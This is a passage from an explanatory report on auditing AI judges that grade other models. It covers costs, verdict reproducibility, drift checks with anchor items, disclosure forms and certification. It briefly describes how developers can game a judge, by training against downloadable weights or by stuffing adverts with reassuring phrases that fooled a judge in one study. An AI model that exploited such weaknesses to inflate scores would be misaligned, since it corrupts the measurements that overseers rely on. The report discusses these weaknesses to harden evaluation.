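| Two more judges, with the same swaps and repeats | 14,400 verdicts | $144 |
| **Total** | | **$3,966** |

Experts account for 95% of the total. The next table shows how much each extra expense would reduce the margin of error. The baseline is 200 labels, one verdict per comparison, PPI++ and the more accurate of the two judges.

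| Extra expense | Extra cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4.9 points |
| Order swaps and repeat runs | $60 | 4.7 points |
| Two more judges, one verdict each | $24 | 4.8 points |
| Verdicts on 9,000 more comparisons | $90 | 4.6 points |
| 200 more expert labels | $3,000 | 3.7 points |

The figure for swaps and repeats is based on a guess that they raise the judge's sensitivity and specificity by two points each, but Soumik's results suggest that they sometimes lower agreement. The figure for the panel is based on an assumed rise of 1.3 points, the improvement Hossain and colleagues measured when three leading models voted.

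The cheap items give better value per dollar, so it makes sense to buy them first, but they soon stop helping. With this judge and 200 labels, even an unlimited number of verdicts would leave a margin of 4.6 points, so further money should go to experts. A margin of one point would take about 4,200 labels, or $63,000. The swaps and repeats are still worth their $60, because they reveal biases that the margin of error doesn't include.

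A panel of judges can cost less than a single judge. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an experiment in which several small models outperformed one large judge and cost up to seven times less. But *CARE* (2026) warns that pooling many judges can compound their biases, so a cheap panel needs its own validation.

Verdicts can also be expensive when the judge has to read long documents or records of an agent's work. At 20 cents each, the 21,600 verdicts in the budget would cost $4,320, more than the experts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports stopping its tests of a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because of the cost. An auditor who can't afford all the verdicts could run the swaps, repeats and extra judges on only a few hundred comparisons.

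### When human grading is cheaper

The budget leaves out the auditor's own fee. Suppose an outside firm charges $20,000 to arrange the contract, get access to the operator's records, do the analysis and write the report. The audit would then cost about $24,000 in total, whoever pays the fee. Experts could grade all 1,200 comparisons without the judge for $18,000.

If the buyer needs only the precision that the judge provides, human grading alone is cheaper unless the operator scores many models. With 200 human labels and the more accurate judge, the margin of error is 4.9 points. Human labels alone reach the same margin with about 334 comparisons, which cost $5,010. The judge therefore saves about $2,000 per model, so an audit with a fixed fee of $20,000 pays for itself only when the operator scores more than 10 models.

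With the lenient judge, the operator would save about $260 per model and would have to score 77 models, so it would do better to replace the judge.

These figures assume 200 new labels for every model. If the judge's error rates prove stable across models, an operator can use fewer labels for each new model and recover the fee sooner. Using the judge also saves more when expert labels cost more. At $60 a label, the saving per model rises to about $8,000, and three models are enough to recover the fee.

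Human grading is a recurring cost. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions that relies on human graders, points out that each new model needs another round of grading, and that the original experts may no longer be available. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so the operator would have to check the new panel against the old one before adding the model to the ranking. The recurring cost hardly matters to a hospital making a one-off choice between two chatbots, and paying doctors to grade a few hundred replies is probably the best use of its money. A leaderboard that adds a model every week would have to pay for the grading, and for some of that checking, every week.

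## Keeping a judge's verdicts reproducible

A leaderboard that has run for a year compares scores that its judge gave months apart. The comparison is fair only if the judge would still give the same verdicts on the same answers. Its verdicts may change even if the operator never changes the prompt or the settings.

### Why the same judge gives different verdicts

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. At a temperature above zero, it picks among the likely words partly at random, so two runs can produce different verdicts. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable word, which should make the verdict repeatable.

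In practice, the probabilities themselves vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosted service processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the judge's explanation depends on that word.

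The company that hosts the judge may also change it. Some model names are aliases that the company can redirect to a newer version. A dated version name normally fixes the model's weights, but the hardware and software around them can still change. Some services return a fingerprint, a code meant to identify the system that produced a response. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that without a fingerprint, auditors can't rule out an unannounced change, even if the model name is fixed. The company eventually retires the version, and outsiders can then no longer run it.

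How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to do:

- **Repeat a score:** run the same judge configuration on the same answers again.
- **Reproduce it elsewhere:** have another team do this with its own account or hardware.
- **Compare scores over time:** grade this month's answers by the same standard as last year's.

Random changes in verdicts mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers, so an operator can often closely reproduce an overall score. A judge that has become slightly more lenient is a bigger problem for comparisons over time, because it raises every new score and averaging doesn't remove the error.

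### Identical requests, different rankings

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether a judge can tell from a partly finished solution if the final answer will be right. They preregistered the study, fixing the method and pass marks before collecting the data. They tried twice to build a reliable judge, logging 52,988 attempted requests, but their judges failed the reliability checks, so they never got to the original question.

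For the first check, a model wrote four solutions to each arithmetic problem. The judge, at temperature zero, estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the researchers ranked the four by these estimates. They then repeated some of the requests to the judge in the same session. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the median correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90.

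The estimates themselves had typically moved by less than one percentage point. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The two closest estimates typically differed by less than a billionth, so the slightest variation could reorder them. The 0.40 therefore shows how unreliable a ranking of near-ties is, and is much weaker evidence about a judge comparing answers of clearly different quality. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems created this difficulty.

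In the second check, a judge ranked ten candidate solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, the researchers resent 100 requests unchanged and got the same ranking for 78 of them. This 78% is a share of rankings, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier correlation of 0.40. It is also a strict measure, because a single swap between neighbours anywhere in the list counts as a failure. The top choice stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order.

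Zhu and Zhang found that rankings varied when the same request was repeated, but they found no drift over seven days. They had first suspected that something had changed overnight, so they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two runs on the same day typically gave identical rankings for 80.5% of requests, and two runs on different days for 80.0%. Five more days of testing gave almost the same result. The tests were too short to show whether rankings drift over a year.

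The researchers also compared four hosted services. Two runs on the same day typically gave identical rankings for 74% of requests with a Mistral model, 77.5% with Qwen, 85% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 88% with DeepSeek. Fingerprints didn't help explain the changes. Mistral and Qwen returned none. OpenAI returned 19 different ones in a day, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than the rest. DeepSeek returned the same fingerprint even when its rankings changed.

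Running the judge on a private server made its verdicts more reproducible, but only when the server had little other work. The judge was an open-weight model, which anyone can download, running on software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Excluding badly formatted replies, 98.7% of its rankings matched when the server was handling no other requests, and 89.3% matched when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy load can therefore cause about as much instability as the hosted services showed, though this doesn't prove that load caused the instability in those services.

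Combining several runs makes verdicts more reproducible and takes fairly little extra computation. Zhu and Zhang's simulation suggests that two separate averages of five rankings each would match exactly about 98% of the time. But averaging cannot settle a true tie. In a simulation of the first check, the result never reached the pass mark, even with 748,000 requests.

Operators should measure a judge's stability before they set any pass mark of their own, because it costs very little. The first 1,000 follow-up requests cost about 3 yuan, or roughly 40 US cents.

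### Fifty verdicts on the same question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 tasks. For each task, each model compared the same two answers 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times. Both answers were usually good, which made the choice difficult.

At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same task. A minority of tasks accounted for most of this. The median across tasks was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but one task reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Two runs disagree with each other more often than these figures suggest. If 14% of runs give the less common of two verdicts, two runs will disagree about 24% of the time, because either run could be the one that gives it.

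Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to variation in the hosted service. However, the study presented the two answers in random order, so the requests weren't identical, and position bias probably caused some of the changes.

A majority vote of three runs matched the 50-run majority about 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. The 15 least stable tasks needed 15 runs to reach 90%. Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs, and 50 for a leaderboard.

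Running every comparison fifty times would be wasteful. Repeated votes only bring the result closer to the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark contains about 14 "incorrect" verdicts, but this treats the less common verdict as wrong when it is sometimes right. Yagubyan's better suggestion is to start with a few runs and repeat only the close comparisons.

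### What this does to a ranking

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much such changes affect a leaderboard. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran four judges on Google's cloud at temperature zero and had each assess ten models' answers ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, the chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari didn't turn off caching, so stored verdicts may partly explain Haiku's low rate.

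The top model was the same in all ten runs of each judge, and no model went from beating the fixed baseline to losing to it. The lower rankings were less stable. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three differed between two runs at least half the time.

Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too small to establish which model was better. A perfectly repeatable judge would have left the same number unresolved. An operator that wants to separate close models should therefore add questions before it runs more repeats.

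### When a judge changes or disappears

Replacing a judge usually changes scores more than rerunning the same one. *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers and hardware, regraded nine models' answers with its usual judge, GPT-5.4 Mini. Every model's score stayed within 1.15 points of the original on a 100-point scale. When GPT-4.1 graded the same answers, it gave each model between 1.2 and 6.7 points more, though the top three kept their order.

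A new judge sometimes scores every model higher by about the same amount, as *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, found when it compared its judge, GPT-5.6, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. But even a small version change can alter the ranking. In Ayyagari's study, switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about five of the 45 model pairs on Arena-Hard and lowered the average MT-Bench score from 8.3 to 7.6.

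On some tests, the choice of judge hardly matters. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade nine models' answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks that GPT-5.4 had already graded. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score differed by more than 0.22 points, probably because most of the tasks had definite answers.

Operators handle the old scores differently. When Artificial Analysis changed its judges in August 2026, it reported how far the index scores had moved. In October, Arena, formerly LMArena, replaced its rules for detecting agents' failed commands with an automated judge. The rules had flagged some correct tests as failures and missed some hidden errors. In its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena reported that many models shifted and promised to recalculate past scores. But Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time,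 so the new ranking alone doesn't show how much of each shift came from the judge.

Retiring a judge model can leave a permanent gap in a study's results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used 12 judges to score Portuguese and English essays, but Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable after the Portuguese part. The researchers kept its Portuguese scores but have no English results for it, and they did not add a substitute. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on Google's platform during the study.

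Stored verdicts keep old results useful after the judge model is no longer available. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page has GPT-4's verdicts for 72 models on all 500 questions. Researchers can use them to recalculate the ranking or check how much it depends on a few questions, but they can't score another model comparably without the original judge.

### Choosing a judge that will last

An operator can download and keep an open-weight judge, rent a dated version of a hosted model, or switch judges whenever a stronger one appears.

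| | Fixed open-weight judge | Dated hosted version | Newest strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can be as good as a closed judge, but may fall behind the models it grades | Good at first, with the same risk later | Often best on hard tasks, but each new judge needs validation |
| Cost | Hardware and staff, so it suits a high volume of verdicts | A fee for each verdict | Often a higher fee, plus the cost of rescoring old answers |
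| Repeatability | Best on a quiet server | Some verdicts change between runs | Some verdicts change, and each upgrade can change the standard |
| How long it lasts | As long as the operator can run it | Until its maker retires it | Until the next upgrade |
| Exposure to gaming | Developers can download it and train against it without limit | Developers can test answers on it for a fee | Developers have less time to adapt to each judge |

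An open-weight judge need not be much less accurate than a closed one. *JudgeArena* (2026) reports that its tuned configurations for open models match or outperform closed judges on datasets of human preferences. But a judge that does well on today's answers may struggle with those of later, stronger models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to judge those later answers future-proofing and treats it as a separate property to test.

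Open weights don't guarantee repeatable verdicts. The open-weight judges that Norman and colleagues tested were about as repeatable as the closed ones. The main advantage of downloading the weights is that nobody can withdraw or replace them. Downloading them also lets an operator produce the signed record that Bicakci proposes for each verdict.

The strongest argument against relying only on an open-weight judge is that developers can game it. Keeping the prompt and rubric secret makes this harder, but a developer with the weights can still try millions of answers and learn what the judge tends to reward. Changing the judge often gives developers less time to do this, but it makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

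For most public leaderboards, a sensible compromise is to use a dated version of a hosted judge alongside a fixed open-weight judge. The hosted judge gives the published score, and the open-weight judge grades a sample of the same answers. If the hosted judge's scores rise and the open-weight judge's don't, the operator has a reason to investigate.

### Anchor items and the trigger for a new audit

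Anchor items are a fixed set of answers that the operator regrades on a schedule. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that they help show whether a rise in a leaderboard's average score comes from better models or a changed judge. Because the anchors and their human labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the anchors' scores must come from the judge.

A practical procedure has six steps:

1. Select private answers from weak and strong models, including some close calls, and have experts label them.
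2. Run the judge on them several times before launch to measure the ordinary variation.
3. Regrade them every month, with caching off, and mix them with normal work.
4. Keep the log of raw verdicts that an auditor needs, and add the full request, the settings and any version name or fingerprint that the service returns.
5. Decide in advance how large a change will trigger a new audit. A new judge version or prompt should always trigger one.
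6. Before replacing a judge, have the old and new judges grade the same answers.

Suppose an operator has 400 anchors, 280 that experts consider good and 120 that they consider bad. An ordinary repeat run changes about 12 verdicts. In the sixth month, 39 verdicts differ from those at launch. The judge now passes 32 answers that it failed at launch and fails 7 that it passed.

| Verdicts on the anchors | At launch | Sixth month |
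|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 252 of 280 (90%) | 259 of 280 (92.5%) |
| Bad answers rejected | 96 of 120 (80%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| All answers passed | 276 of 400 (69%) | 301 of 400 (75.25%) |

If the judge hadn't changed, switches in the two directions would be about equally common. The operator can test this by dividing the difference between them by the square root of their total:

(32 − 7) / √(32 + 7) = 25 / 6.24 ≈ 4.0.

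A result above 2 is unusual in a single test, but an operator that tests every month will see one by chance in about four years out of ten. With a limit of 3, false alarms would occur in about one year in 30. The result of 4.0 is above that limit, so the operator should stop publishing new scores and order an audit.

The operator should also act if far more verdicts change than usual, say more than 22, even if the changes in each direction balance. The judge may have become more lenient towards one style of answer and stricter towards another. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests charts that add up small deviations over successive checks. These can reveal a persistent shift too small to cross the limit in any one month.

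A new model with 70% good answers would now score about 75%. If the operator ignored the alarm and corrected that score with the judge's error rates from launch, it would get 79%, nine points too high. With the new error rates, the same correction gives 70%, provided that they apply to this model. If the fifth month's check was clean, the operator mainly needs to regrade the answers it has scored since then.

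With 400 anchors, the operator would probably miss a shift of less than about three points. Detecting a shift doesn't require human labels, because the operator only compares new verdicts with stored ones. At one cent per verdict, it could regrade 4,000 unlabelled answers for $40 and detect a shift of about 0.8 points. The labels on the original 400 would then help show whether the judge had become more or less accurate.

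Fixed anchors can't show how well the judge scores new kinds of answer, so the operator also needs fresh labels from time to time. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 new items a week. The team revises the judge's rubric if the judge's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. It also keeps the old rubric in case the new one is worse. One weakness of the two-standard-deviation threshold is that it sets a lower standard for the judge when the raters differ more in accuracy.

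If the audit leads to a new judge, the results of the overlap period determine what happens to the old scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes. Suppose the old judge gave three models 74, 72 and 67:

- If the new judge gives them 78, 76 and 71, it may simply be four points more lenient, and the operator can adjust for that.
- If it gives them 75, 77 and 70, the order has changed. No single adjustment can fix this, so the operator has to rescore the answers.
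- If it can no longer tell good anchors from bad ones, the operator shouldn't publish its scores.

Rescoring is usually affordable. Rescoring 20 models with 400 stored answers each takes 8,000 verdicts, which costs $80 at one cent per verdict. An operator should therefore rescore everything when it can, and adjust old scores only for models whose answers it no longer has. If the old judge is no longer available, its stored verdicts can replace a new run, as long as the operator also kept the answers.

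## Deciding what to disclose and what to certify

An operator that has validated its judge and kept records still has to decide how much of this to tell readers and whether to ask an outside body to certify the judge. Public bodies published a good deal of advice on disclosure in 2026, nearly all of it voluntary.

### What the official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as preliminary advice for anyone who evaluates language models, including outside evaluators. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should document what they are measuring, give a margin of error with each score and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft recommends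 automated benchmarks mainly for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and describes them as less effective for subjective ones. This is a problem for automated judges, because operators mostly need them for answers that no simple program can verify.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft suggests reporting results for individual questions as well as averages and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. When an AI judge scores a test, results for individual questions would show each verdict, which outsiders need to recalculate the score.

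Two of the public comments describe how automated grading can go wrong. The National Fair Housing Alliance tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, reports that staff who read the raw data found invented content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance also asks for a written plan for replacing any judge model that its maker retires. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors distort both an agent's average score and the measure of how well its confidence matches its results. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that was rightly confident looked overconfident whenever a faulty answer key marked it wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading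 errors, nearly every agent seemed better at predicting its own failures.

NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The centre that wrote the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives the new name and a remit that is still limited to guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. The centre's newest draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November, is about how to measure the help that people get from AI.

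The most direct official advice on judges comes from a network of AI institutes and government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates it to 24 July 2026. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, the members tell outside evaluators to:

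- check the judge's verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample
- test the judge for bias, and check that its stated confidence matches its accuracy
- use the same rubric and the same judge for every model in a comparison
- keep the judge's logs as well as the evaluated model's, with the version, provider and settings
- tune the evaluation on different items from those used for the final result.

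The last point is about getting the best performance out of the evaluated model, but it also applies to a judge. An operator that rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge matches 200 human labels can't use the same labels to show how good the judge is.

This advice is sound, but it sets no sample size or minimum agreement and doesn't specify who should provide the human judgements. An operator could claim to follow it after having interns label 30 easy answers or after paying independent doctors to label 1,000. The advice also excludes several uses of judges, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and of how an agent behaves over a long task.

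### Which rules bind anyone

| Document | Who it is for | What it asks that affects a judge | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Anyone who evaluates language models | Margins of error, limited claims, results for each question | No |
| The international network's guidance | Outside evaluators | Human checks on a sample, judge logs | No |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Makers of the most advanced models | Valid and reproducible evaluations, outside evaluators | Companies choose whether to sign |
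| EU AI Act | The same companies | Evaluation of models that pose systemic risks | Yes |

Companies can comply with the AI Act by following the EU's code or in some other way, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations in this chapter. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

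Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator set out to test and not a flaw in the procedure. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that someone else can get it again. A bad judge can undermine all three. If it gives higher scores to answers in Markdown, a difference in formatting will look like a difference in safety. If the company validated it only on easy cases, its verdicts may not hold for hard ones. If its maker has retired it, nobody can repeat the evaluation.

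The code exempts the "lighter-touch" evaluations that companies run between full assessments, such as automated ones, from Appendix 3. A judge must therefore meet the requirements if it supplies evidence for the full assessment before release, but not if a company uses it only for these lighter checks.

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test their models. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists exemptions for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Even without an exemption, the evaluator may test the model with a judge that nobody has audited. The code doesn't cover a leaderboard operator that builds no models.

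### A one-page disclosure

Readers therefore know mostly what a judge's operator chooses to tell them about it, which is usually very little. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces free software for stress-testing judges, observes that benchmark results rarely come with systematic evidence about how reliable the judge model, rubric and prompt are.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge. They cover the purpose of the evaluation, the choice of criteria, the trial phase, the final configuration and the evidence that it works. An operator might not think to ask some of them, such as whose values the criteria reflect, what harm a wrong score could do and when to retire the judge. The paper doesn't test whether filling in the cards leads to better evaluations. None of the questions is directly about ties between the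 judge and the evaluated models. Few buyers would read 45 answers, so the full set is more useful as a working file for the operator and its auditor.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes an AI platform for analysing brain scans, shows how much can be disclosed in a few lines. It reports a human check of the platform's judges, in which the researchers drew a random 20% of the scored results (272 items) and agreed with the judges on 261 of them (kappa 0.94). All 11 disagreements were on the same test and differed by a single step on the scale, and the judges were usually stricter. The researchers also released the full list of graded items. However, they compared each item with the judge's recorded verdict, and people who can see a verdict tend to go along with it. They also checked their own judges, so this is a first-party audit, and they should say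 so prominently.

The page below is for a fictional judge on a fictional medical benchmark that ranks eight chatbots.

| Item | What the operator discloses |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides whether a reply to an adult patient's written question in English is acceptable. Not tested on emergencies or drug doses |
| Configuration | Larch 4, version of 3 August 2026, through its maker's API at temperature zero. Prompt 3.2 and rubric 2.0, with published hashes. One verdict per reply. An unreadable verdict counts as a fail |
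| Reference labels | 400 replies, 50 chosen at random from each chatbot. Two practising doctors labelled every reply without seeing the judge's verdict and agreed on 88%. A third doctor settled the rest. The operator used none of these replies to tune the prompt |
| Agreement | The judge passed 242 of 260 acceptable replies (93%) and rejected 112 of 140 unacceptable ones (80%). Raw agreement 88.5%, kappa 0.74 |
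| Stability and bias | An identical repeat changed 2% of verdicts. Padding the replies changed 6%, mostly from fail to pass. Adding Markdown changed 3% |
| Ties to evaluated models | Larch's maker also makes two of the eight chatbots. The judge passed 9 of their 35 unacceptable replies (26%) and 19 of the others' 105 (18%) |
| Funding | The operator earns 40% of its income from companies it ranks. It paid the list price for the judge |
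| Audit | 14 October 2026, by an outside statistician who recalculated a sample of scores from the raw verdicts (about AAL-2). The operator paid a fixed fee and could not block the report |
| Valid until | 14 April 2027, or any change to the configuration |

The counts matter more than the percentages because readers can do their own calculations with the counts. If the judge passes 90% of one chatbot's replies and 60% of another's, the correction formula gives about 96% and 55%. The real gap is about 41 points instead of 30, if the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots.

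The counts also show how uncertain the estimate of favouritism is. The judge was eight points more lenient towards its own family's bad replies, but with only 35 of those replies, the margin of error is about 16 points. The doctors would have to label about four times as many replies to halve it. An operator could truthfully write "we found no significant bias", and many readers would take that to mean there was none. Printing the 9 and the 35 makes that misreading much less likely.

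Operators will probably be most reluctant to fill in the funding line. Chehbouni and colleagues include a question about who pays for the evaluation, which is useful because a reader who knows that the ranked companies supply 40% of the operator's income can decide how much weight to give an audit the operator did itself.

### How much to publish

Chehbouni and colleagues want operators to publish their final prompts so that others can reproduce the scores. That is clearly right for a one-off academic study, but when companies compete to top a leaderboard, developers can learn from a public prompt what to train for.

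An experiment with financial advertising shows how serious this can be. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) gave a judge a list of phrases typical of compliant adverts, then tested it on adverts that broke the rules but contained short reassuring statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss". The judge's accuracy fell from 74% to 27% on one of the study's two rules. The statements seem to have been of the same kind as the examples in the judge's prompt, so anyone who had read the prompt could have written them.

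Leaked test questions are a separate danger, because a model trained on them will score too high even with a perfect judge. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's new testing programme prevents models from seeing its test data in advance. Releasing transcripts, as AI 800-2 suggests, could undermine this protection, since a transcript contains the question. An operator with private questions can release transcripts for a small public sample and show the rest only to its auditor.

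The operator can publish everything on the one-page disclosure without revealing the prompt or any questions. Only the bias results are a doubtful case, because developers could learn from them that padding answers raises scores. But developers can learn this anyway by submitting long and short versions of a model, while a hospital comparing chatbots can't, so keeping the results secret would mostly disadvantage the hospital. If the bias is large, the operator should fix it before publishing, or deduct points for length as HealthBench does.

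Some operators may object, fairly while disclosure is voluntary, that it penalises honesty, since a rival that tests nothing has no embarrassing figures to report. A standard form helps a little, because leaving a field such as "Reference labels" blank also reflects badly on an operator.

### How laboratories and certifiers work

A disclosure is the operator's own statement, while a certification is an independent body's statement that the judge meets a written standard. Other industries have long used certification, and they generally rely on two international standards, one for the laboratories that test products and one for the bodies that certify them.

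ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to have competent staff, show that their test methods work, estimate the uncertainty of their results and keep records that let someone else trace those results. Laboratories must also check their results regularly, for example by testing the same samples as other laboratories and comparing findings. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, sends assessors to verify all this. Accreditation covers only the tests on a published list, so a laboratory accredited to test toys for lead isn't automatically accredited to test whether they burn.

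ISO/IEC 17065 covers the bodies that certify products, processes and services. A typical certification works like this:

1. A scheme sets out the requirements and how to test them.
2. The applicant describes the exact product it wants certified.
3. The certifier evaluates the product, often using an accredited laboratory.
4. Somebody who took no part in the evaluation reviews the evidence and decides.
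5. The certifier issues the certificate, makes follow-up checks if the scheme requires them, and suspends or withdraws the certificate if the product no longer complies.

The certifier may not design or make what it certifies, or advise the client on it. A firm that had written a judge's prompt therefore could not certify that judge.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to decide how to treat results close to the limit, and that decision can determine whether a judge passes. Suppose a scheme requires a judge to reject at least 75% of unacceptable replies. The fictional judge rejected 80% of 140, with a margin of error of 6.6 points. It passes under a simple rule that looks only at the measured rate, but fails under a strict rule that requires the whole range to be above the limit, because the true rate could be as low as 73.4%. To pass the strict rule with the same 80%, the operator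 would need about 250 unacceptable replies, so doctors would have to label about 700 replies in all.

### What a judge certificate could say

A certificate for "Larch 4 as a judge" would be almost meaningless, because a judge's accuracy depends on its prompt and, as Norman and colleagues found, on its task. A useful certificate would say something like this:

*The judge configuration with the hash printed below met version 1 of the scheme for deciding whether English replies to adult patients' written questions are acceptable. The laboratory tested it on replies from the eight listed chatbots on 14 October 2026. It passed 93% of acceptable replies and rejected 80% of unacceptable ones. This certificate expires on 14 April 2027, or as soon as any part of the configuration changes.*

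The certificate should also include the margins of error. If the operator adds a ninth chatbot, the certificate doesn't automatically apply to that model's scores, because a judge's error rates can differ from model to model.

The configuration has to include everything that can affect a verdict. Sarkar tested a cheaper system that counted keywords first and called the judge only in doubtful cases. On ordinary adverts under one rule, the combined system was 94% accurate, compared with 96% for the judge alone. On rule-breaking adverts stuffed with the right words, the judge alone scored 92% and the combined system scored 0%, because the keyword counter classified them with high confidence and never passed them to the judge. A certificate for the judge alone would have been no use for assessing the combined system.

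### A candidate test

Sarkar's benchmark could be a starting point for a certification test because it reports four results separately: accuracy, accuracy on reworded text, accuracy on text written to fool the judge, and calibration. When a well-calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, for example, it is right about 80% of the time.

The benchmark has 168 fictional adverts for crypto-assets and two rules from the UK's financial regulator. One requires adverts to be "fair, clear and not misleading". The other, part of the regulator's Consumer Duty, requires firms to "deliver good outcomes". Of the adverts, 100 are ordinary, 30 are reworded, 28 are stuffed with misleading phrases and 10 are borderline cases. The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Sarkar had a second judge, Kimi K2.6, assess the same adverts.

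| | "Fair, clear and not misleading" | "Deliver good outcomes" |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge's accuracy, ordinary adverts | 96% | 74% |
| Main judge's accuracy, stuffed adverts | 92% | 27% |
| Kappa between the two judges, ordinary adverts | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Kappa between the two judges, stuffed adverts | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The design has two strengths. Sarkar fixed the rubric publicly before scoring anything, and reported the four results separately, so a good average can't mask a judge's severe weakness. On the stuffed adverts under the second rule, simple text-matching models did best, at 67%, but they did no better than guessing on ordinary adverts. A certification scheme should therefore set a minimum for each result, since a method can do well on one of them because it is too crude to be fooled.

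But the benchmark is much too small to certify anything. If all 28 stuffed adverts produced usable verdicts, 92% and 27% correspond to 12 right out of 13 and 4 out of 15. With 4 out of 15, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%. The fall from 74% is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The labels are weaker still, because the model that wrote the adverts was given a target verdict for each one, and that target served as the correct answer. No compliance lawyer checked whether the adverts meant to break the rule did so. The main judge was also the same model that had written the adverts. Sarkar argues that the low agreement with Kimi shows that the fault lies in the judge and not in the adverts. The two judges did judge the stuffed adverts differently, but without Kimi's own accuracy we can't tell which was right, and badly labelled or ambiguous adverts could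 also cause disagreement.

Sarkar also left out malformed replies, which made up 7% to 16% of the main judge's output on ordinary adverts. If they counted as errors, the accuracy of 96% would fall to between 81% and 89%. A certification scheme has to decide in advance how to count such replies, because an operator in production can't simply drop them.

Calibration may be hard to require for now because many judges give only a verdict. The main judge did state its confidence, which was off by 22 to 27 points on average, and a simple statistical adjustment based on 20 adverts cut this error to between 4 and 10 points. Norman and colleagues call calibration a natural addition to their protocol once more providers reveal the probabilities behind each answer. Their protocol already covers order swaps and repeat runs, which Sarkar's benchmark lacks, so a scheme could combine them and add tests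 for style and family favouritism.

### Whether existing schemes cover judges

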